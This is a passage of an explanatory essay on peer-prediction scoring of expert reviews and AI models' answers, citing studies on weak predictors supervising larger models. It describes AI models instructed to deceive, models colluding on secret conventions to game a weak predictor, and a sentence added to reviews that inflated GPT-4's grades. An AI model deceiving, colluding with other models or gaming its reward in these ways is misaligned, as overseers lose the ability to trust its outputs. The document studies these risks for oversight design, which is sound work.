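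Such a limit reduces the damage one person can do but doesn't make honesty more profitable. In the shareholder example, the value of hiding a flag depended on the total number of verdicts about the company, not on how many the shareholder gave. The limit also can't go below a third if the buyer can find only three neurosurgeons. Rubrics have the same problem because they often have a single author. A second expert with no stake in the subject could review the criteria before the developer uses them.

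### Has anyone been caught?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a paid expert misreporting to steer an AI model towards a particular view. The closest case is that of the anonymous contractor who told Cox they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. That contractor wanted to damage the models, not to promote a treatment or a cause, and nobody has confirmed the account.

Hao and Duan mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate the chance of rain, as an example of people exaggerating to gain influence. But forecasters may instead do this because they expect more complaints about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

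The lack of known cases is weak evidence that steering is rare, because a slanted label looks like an honest difference of opinion and data companies mostly check for chatbot use and low effort. A buyer could test for steering by planting flaws in reports on different subjects and comparing how many each expert finds on each subject. If an expert finds 24 of 30 flaws in other reports but only 12 of 30 in reports about one company, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The expert may know less about that company's work, so the buyer should ask for their reasons before accusing them.

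## Can written judgements, including those of AI models, be scored this way?

Experts who train AI models often write critiques, rubrics and model answers. The classic peer prediction rules can't score these texts because the rules need a fixed list of possible answers. A language model can make scoring possible by estimating how likely one text is, given another. Researchers first used these estimates to score people's reviews, and later to score AI models' answers.

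### Using one review to predict another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, adapted the original peer prediction mechanism, which turns one expert's verdict into a forecast of a colleague's:

1. Two experts review the same item without seeing each other's work.
2. The buyer gives the first review to a language model and asks it for a second reviewer's opinion.
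3. Instead of letting the model write freely, the buyer calculates how likely it was to produce the second expert's actual review. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.
4. The first expert's score is the logarithm of that probability, as under the logarithmic scoring rule.

The language model estimates how one verdict predicts another, so the buyer doesn't need to know this. A follow-up, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), subtracts from the score the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the second review without reading the first. The first expert can't influence that number, so the incentives stay the same, and the score now measures how much the first review helped the model predict the second.

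Suppose the second expert wrote that a report confuses milligrams with micrograms, and the model gives this criticism a 1% chance before it reads the first review. If the first reviewer pointed out the same error, the chance might rise to 20%, for a score of ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If the first reviewer only asked for a clearer section on dosing, the chance might rise to 2%, for a score of 0.7. If the first reviewer praised the doses as accurate, the chance might fall to 0.5%, for a score of −0.7.

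Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities, an assumption they call strong. Because some commercial chatbots don't provide access to their probabilities, Lu and colleagues also tried a rougher method. GPT-4 splits the second review into separate judgements and rates how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each one, from −3 to 3.

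The researchers tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and on almost 200,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. The ICLR reviews dated from 2020, when few reviewers could have used AI. In each trial, the researchers scored one review against another of the same item. They then replaced the first review with a review of something else, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other judgement, and scored the result. The average score fell in every experiment, but on Yelp, where reviews are short and varied, some individual scores rose almost as often as they fell.

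### Removing shared style and obvious facts

One review can help predict another without containing any insight. A review of a machine learning paper written from the abstract alone still helps predict that another review will use words such as "training". Similar vocabulary and sentence structure can also make reviews easier to predict from each other. Lu and colleagues call these shortcuts, and they are another kind of cheap signal.

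They had a language model rewrite all the reviews in a standard format to reduce the effect of style. They also gave the predicting model the paper's abstract, so that reviews wouldn't score for stating obvious facts. Suppose a report describes a clinical trial of a heart valve, and the second review mentions the trial. If the model hasn't read a summary of the report, a first review that mentions the trial might raise the predicted chance that the second does too from 5% to 50%, for a score of 2.3. If the model has read a summary, the chance is already 50% and the first review's mention scores 0. The dosing error still scores 3.0, provided the summary doesn't reveal it.

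Lu and colleagues then replaced the first human review of each paper with one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in 500 trials for each. The last column converts their averages into the chance that the human review scores higher, assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did:

| AI reviewer | Model reads the abstract | Average human lead | Standard deviation | Chance that the human scores higher |
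|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

Using the abstract improves the scoring most when human reviews are compared with GPT-4's. The GPT-4 review still scores higher more than a third of the time, so a bonus for a single review would depend mostly on luck. To have a 95% chance of ranking the humans above GPT-4, a buyer would have to average the scores over about 20 papers if the scoring uses the abstract, or about 135 if it doesn't.

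The lead over GPT-4 was also much smaller than over GPT-3.5, and current models are far stronger than either. A buyer today might give the predicting model a chatbot's full review instead of an abstract, so that experts earn nothing for repeating the review. Zhang and colleagues, who condition verdicts on a chatbot's answers, suggest extending their method to text.

Experts who write reviews can also earn little for correct findings. If a report contains three equally visible flaws and each expert describes only one, two careful experts will choose the same flaw a third of the time. When they choose different flaws, each earns little. An expert also earns little for finding something that nobody else would notice, although that may be the finding the buyer most wants.

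### Comparing a review with a trusted one

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, avoid this dependence on colleagues by scoring each review against one from a trusted person. This makes their method a written version of the golden question, not a form of peer prediction. They developed it for university courses in which students review each other's homework and the instructor reviews some of the same submissions:

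1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several answers to the same problem and lists the points they raise, such as whether a proof's base case is correct.
2. For each point, the model records whether each instructor review is positive or negative. This shows how common each mistake is.
3. The model records whether a student's review is positive, negative or silent on each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's position with the instructor's.

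The scoring rule gives more credit for noticing something unusual. If the instructor finds a certain mistake in 10% of the submissions, the scores are:

| Student's review | Instructor finds the mistake | Instructor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 1 | 0.44 |
| Says this part is correct | 0 | 0.56 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework has an expected score of at most 0.5, whatever they write. Wu and Hartline prove that this holds even if the language model misreads text or the student tries to trick it. Their proof that honesty earns the highest expected score assumes that the model reads correctly, and that the student either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common the mistake is. The careful expert in the flaw-review example doesn't fit the second assumption, because signs of a flaw leave them only 47% sure there is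 one.

The tests covered two undergraduate classes on algorithms and a graduate class on mechanism design. GPT-4 did the reading. The table shows how closely different rankings of the students agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It uses the version that counted only the two topics with the most points, which was meant to ignore easy remarks about length or typing errors:

| Rankings compared | Algorithms 1 (23 students) | Algorithms 2 (24 students) | Mechanism design (12 students) |
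|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and the instructor's marks for reviews | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 grading directly and the instructor's marks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and overall course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 grading directly and overall course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| The instructor's marks and overall course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Wu and Hartline conclude that their scores may be less noisy than the instructor's. That is possible, but the classes were very small. With 12 students, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.9. That figure also comes from the most consistent of the four versions they tried. Two of the others correlated at only about 0.3 with the instructor's marks in the second algorithms class.

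There is stronger evidence that direct grading is easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to the students' reviews telling the grader, GPT-4, to give a slightly higher score. Although GPT-4's instructions warned it about such tricks, the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How the scores compare with an AI judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tests on several scores, using seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Their group includes the inventors of both methods. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, they checked whether each score agreed with human ratings, fell when they removed information from a text, and stayed level when they reworded the text, padded it with empty sentences or made its claims bolder.

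Two scores apply the idea behind correlated agreement to text. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) introduced the first, which uses a language model to judge whether two texts describe the same item, then subtracts the model's answer for a text about an unrelated item. Xu and colleagues refined this by splitting the reference text into statements and asking whether the candidate text supports each one.

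| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Lost information not penalised (37 tests) | Manipulation rewarded (30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Gain in log-probability | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Comparison of whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Comparison of statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The AI judges came closest to human ratings but were much easier to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded manipulation in 20 tests as a judge and in none when it compared statements, so the model itself was not the cause. A perfect record on manipulation can be misleading, because a score that barely responds to anything would also pass. But the comparison of statements missed only three of the 37 losses of information, while the comparison of whole texts missed 15, so the statement comparison's record on manipulation is more convincing.

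Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their manipulations in advance. A contractor who earns money from the score, or a model in training, could keep trying new ones until one worked.

### Scoring AI models' own answers

Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to AI models whose answers nobody can reliably check. Each comparison involves three models. The source is the model being evaluated, and the target is another model that answered the same question. The predictor reads the source's answer and estimates the target's. Qiu and colleagues call the predictor an "expert", although it can be a very weak model.

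1. Every participating model answers the question.
2. The predictor estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer, and again after seeing it.
3. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).
4. The participants change roles until each has been the source for every target, and the buyer adds up the scores. If there are several predictors, each of them does the same.

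The predictor also reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to learn how they tend to respond. The algorithm includes a reward for accurate predictors, but the experiments didn't use it.

Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle in their conference slides to illustrate why a better answer should be a better predictor of other answers. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who works out that it is four can often guess that other people will say three, while someone who says three has no reason to expect others to say four. But the score reflects this only if the predictor can guess the popular mistake from the correct answer.

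### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and predictors have a common prior. Answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. The second theorem, which relies on a large and varied group instead of a common prior, guarantees only that nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying when everyone else is honest.

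The group may have to be very large. Suppose a question has four possible answers, participants' probabilities for any answer differ by at most a factor of ten, and seeing one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of ten. The theorem then requires about 3,600 participants and as many predictors to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that lying gains no more than 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the main experiments used only four participants and one predictor.

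In the theorems, a model is honest if it reports the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is wrong.

### Training an 8B model with a 0.135B predictor

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to measure the results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and one copy had instructions to deceive. The predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters.

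Researchers first made a Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using an AI judge's ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This shows that a tiny model's scores can contain useful information, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so the damaged model may mostly have learnt to imitate them. The researchers also calculated the scores before training began, which gave the model no chance to search for answers that would fool the predictor. The training repaired a deliberately damaged model, but it changed an ordinary Llama model little, and there is no sign that it made that model more truthful.

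### Evaluating models far larger than the predictor

In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested whether they could use the scores to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. An AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size.

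Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. A juror who can't work out the case alone has to rely on an informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm than they would with a juror who can. The gap between the scores for honest and deceptive testimony therefore widens.

Honesty and correctness are different, however. This table shows how well the scores tracked whether each answer was correct, for predictors and judges of different sizes:

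| Size in billions of parameters | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with a small predictor, but the largest judge did best overall. A weak supervisor is therefore useful mainly where no strong and trustworthy judge exists. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations tend to be low when one of the two measures can only be right or wrong. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why the one for the largest predictor is negative.

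When the researchers averaged the results by subject, the overall correlation rose to 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect the method works better where participants have more similar beliefs. Buyers of legal or cultural judgement should therefore expect less from it than buyers of mathematical judgement.

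The theory also doesn't fully explain why the method can rank two models. If the predictor's probabilities are consistent, two answers raise each other's probability by the same factor, so two models should get the same score from each other on every question. In tests with an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of the questions, depending on the models. The theorems explain why lying shouldn't improve a model's score, but the ranking must depend on something else, such as quirks of the predictor. A buyer should therefore test each predictor on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

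### When the models share a mistake

Models often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

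*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found a similar problem with three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, because the models tended to fail on the same questions, often after reading the same misleading evidence.

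Scoring by mutual predictability can reward mistakes that models share. Suppose a predictor assigns a 30% chance to a tempting wrong answer, and raises that to 90% after seeing another model give it. Two models that both make the mistake each score ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. If seeing the correct answer lowers the chance of the wrong one to 20%, a model that answers correctly when the other does not scores ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.4. It would gain only if the predictor recognised the question as a trap and expected others to answer wrongly, which a weak predictor may be unable to do in a specialist field.

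Qiu and colleagues tested a related objection, that honest answers might win merely because they resemble each other. They used models from three families, with an honest and a deceptive copy of each, and small predictors still worked well. The predictors also worked well with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained for human approval, which had learnt to mislead people without being told to. These results are good evidence against the objection, but three families can still share an error, and in most of the tests the deceptive models had been told to lie and were not repeating something they believed.

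Coordinated deception is harder to handle. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion, which they call an open problem.

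### Would training find the honest equilibrium?

Under the theorems, nobody gains by being the only one to lie. But training can change all the participants at once, especially when they are copies of the same model. If a small change in the model's habits makes all the copies easier to predict, training may reinforce that change even though no copy would have gained by making it alone.

Suppose two AI reviewers in the flaw-review example are as careful as the human experts and earn the logarithmic reward for their verdicts. If both are honest, each earns 0.04 a report on average. If both flag every report while the predictor is still based on careful reviewing, each earns ln(0.43/0.17) ≈ 0.93 a report, and neither would gain by being the first to stop.

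The first theorem rules this out by assuming that the predictor correctly models how the participants behave. Once it has learnt that they flag everything, it predicts a flag, so flagging earns nothing. The three earlier questions in the prompt give it some chance to learn this, but a frozen predictor with 135 million parameters may not keep up with a model that is still changing.

A more complicated scheme could succeed even if the predictor learns that the reviewers always agree. If both reviewers flag reports whose word count is divisible by six, each earns about 0.46, more than ten times the honest reward. They would earn nothing against a strong predictor, which could count the words and predict the verdict, but they would earn the full amount against a weak one that couldn't count them. The theorems exclude such schemes by assuming that each participant has a single private signal,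 but a real model can respond to any feature of a question. So although a weak predictor can make deception easier to detect in the experiments, it can also make secret conventions harder to detect.

Nobody appears to have shown this happening with Qiu and colleagues' reward. But *PROVE* (2026), which studies a different game, describes how AI models that check each other's work drift towards collusion. If more than half the work is correct, accepting it without evidence earns a higher reward than rejecting it.

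### Later work on the method

The paper came out at ICLR in 2026 and appears to have no independent replication or detailed published criticism. Other researchers are developing related rewards. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 project that trains models to reason without an answer key, using rewards inspired by peer prediction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

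*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the other participants with repeated runs of the same model. In one version, the buyer runs the model twice on the same task and deducts a point if the answers differ. If they match, the buyer runs the model on other randomly chosen tasks until the same answer appears, and awards one point fewer than the number of these extra runs. A model that always gives the same answer earns no points, because the first extra run matches.

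This removes the need for honest colleagues, but the score measures how much the answers depend on the task, not whether they are correct. A model that flags reports by word count would therefore get an excellent score. The method also needs independent repeated answers to the same case, which are easy to get from a model but not from a doctor who remembers it.

### What this could change for paid experts

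The clearest use is sorting work before an expert sees it. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring two 8B models on 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor. Even at $10 an hour, that costs at most about 2 cents a question, while half an hour of a doctor's time costs $90 at the highest advertised rates. A developer could use the scores to compare two versions of a model in mathematics, then send experts the answers on which the scores and other checks disagree.

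Written reviews could go through a similar filter. If several experts review each report, the buyer can use each expert's average score over many reviews to find those whose comments are generic or belong to another report, and spot-check their work first. If a trusted specialist has already reviewed some of the reports, the buyer can grade any number of other reviews of those reports by comparing statements or using *ElicitationGPT*. This would replace some of the checking that contractors now do on each other's comments, but a specialist would still have to write the reference reviews.

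Scoring of this kind is less promising for rubrics. Lu and colleagues, and Wu and Hartline, tested it on reviews, which describe what is right or wrong with a particular piece of work. A rubric also sets how many points to deduct for each fault. If a buyer scored one lawyer's rubric by how well it helped a model predict another's, the safest choice would be to list standard criteria that every lawyer includes. Giving the model a chatbot's draft rubric would remove the reward for standard criteria, but a valuable criterion that only one lawyer thought of would still earn little, so someone would have to judge whether it belonged.

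People also have to make judgements that agreement between models can't replace. A lawyer has to check the law when all the models repeat the same misconception, and a researcher has to spot a flaw that earlier reviewers missed. Doctors still have to state their own preferences, and when a developer's experts follow different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, the developer still has to choose which standard to use.
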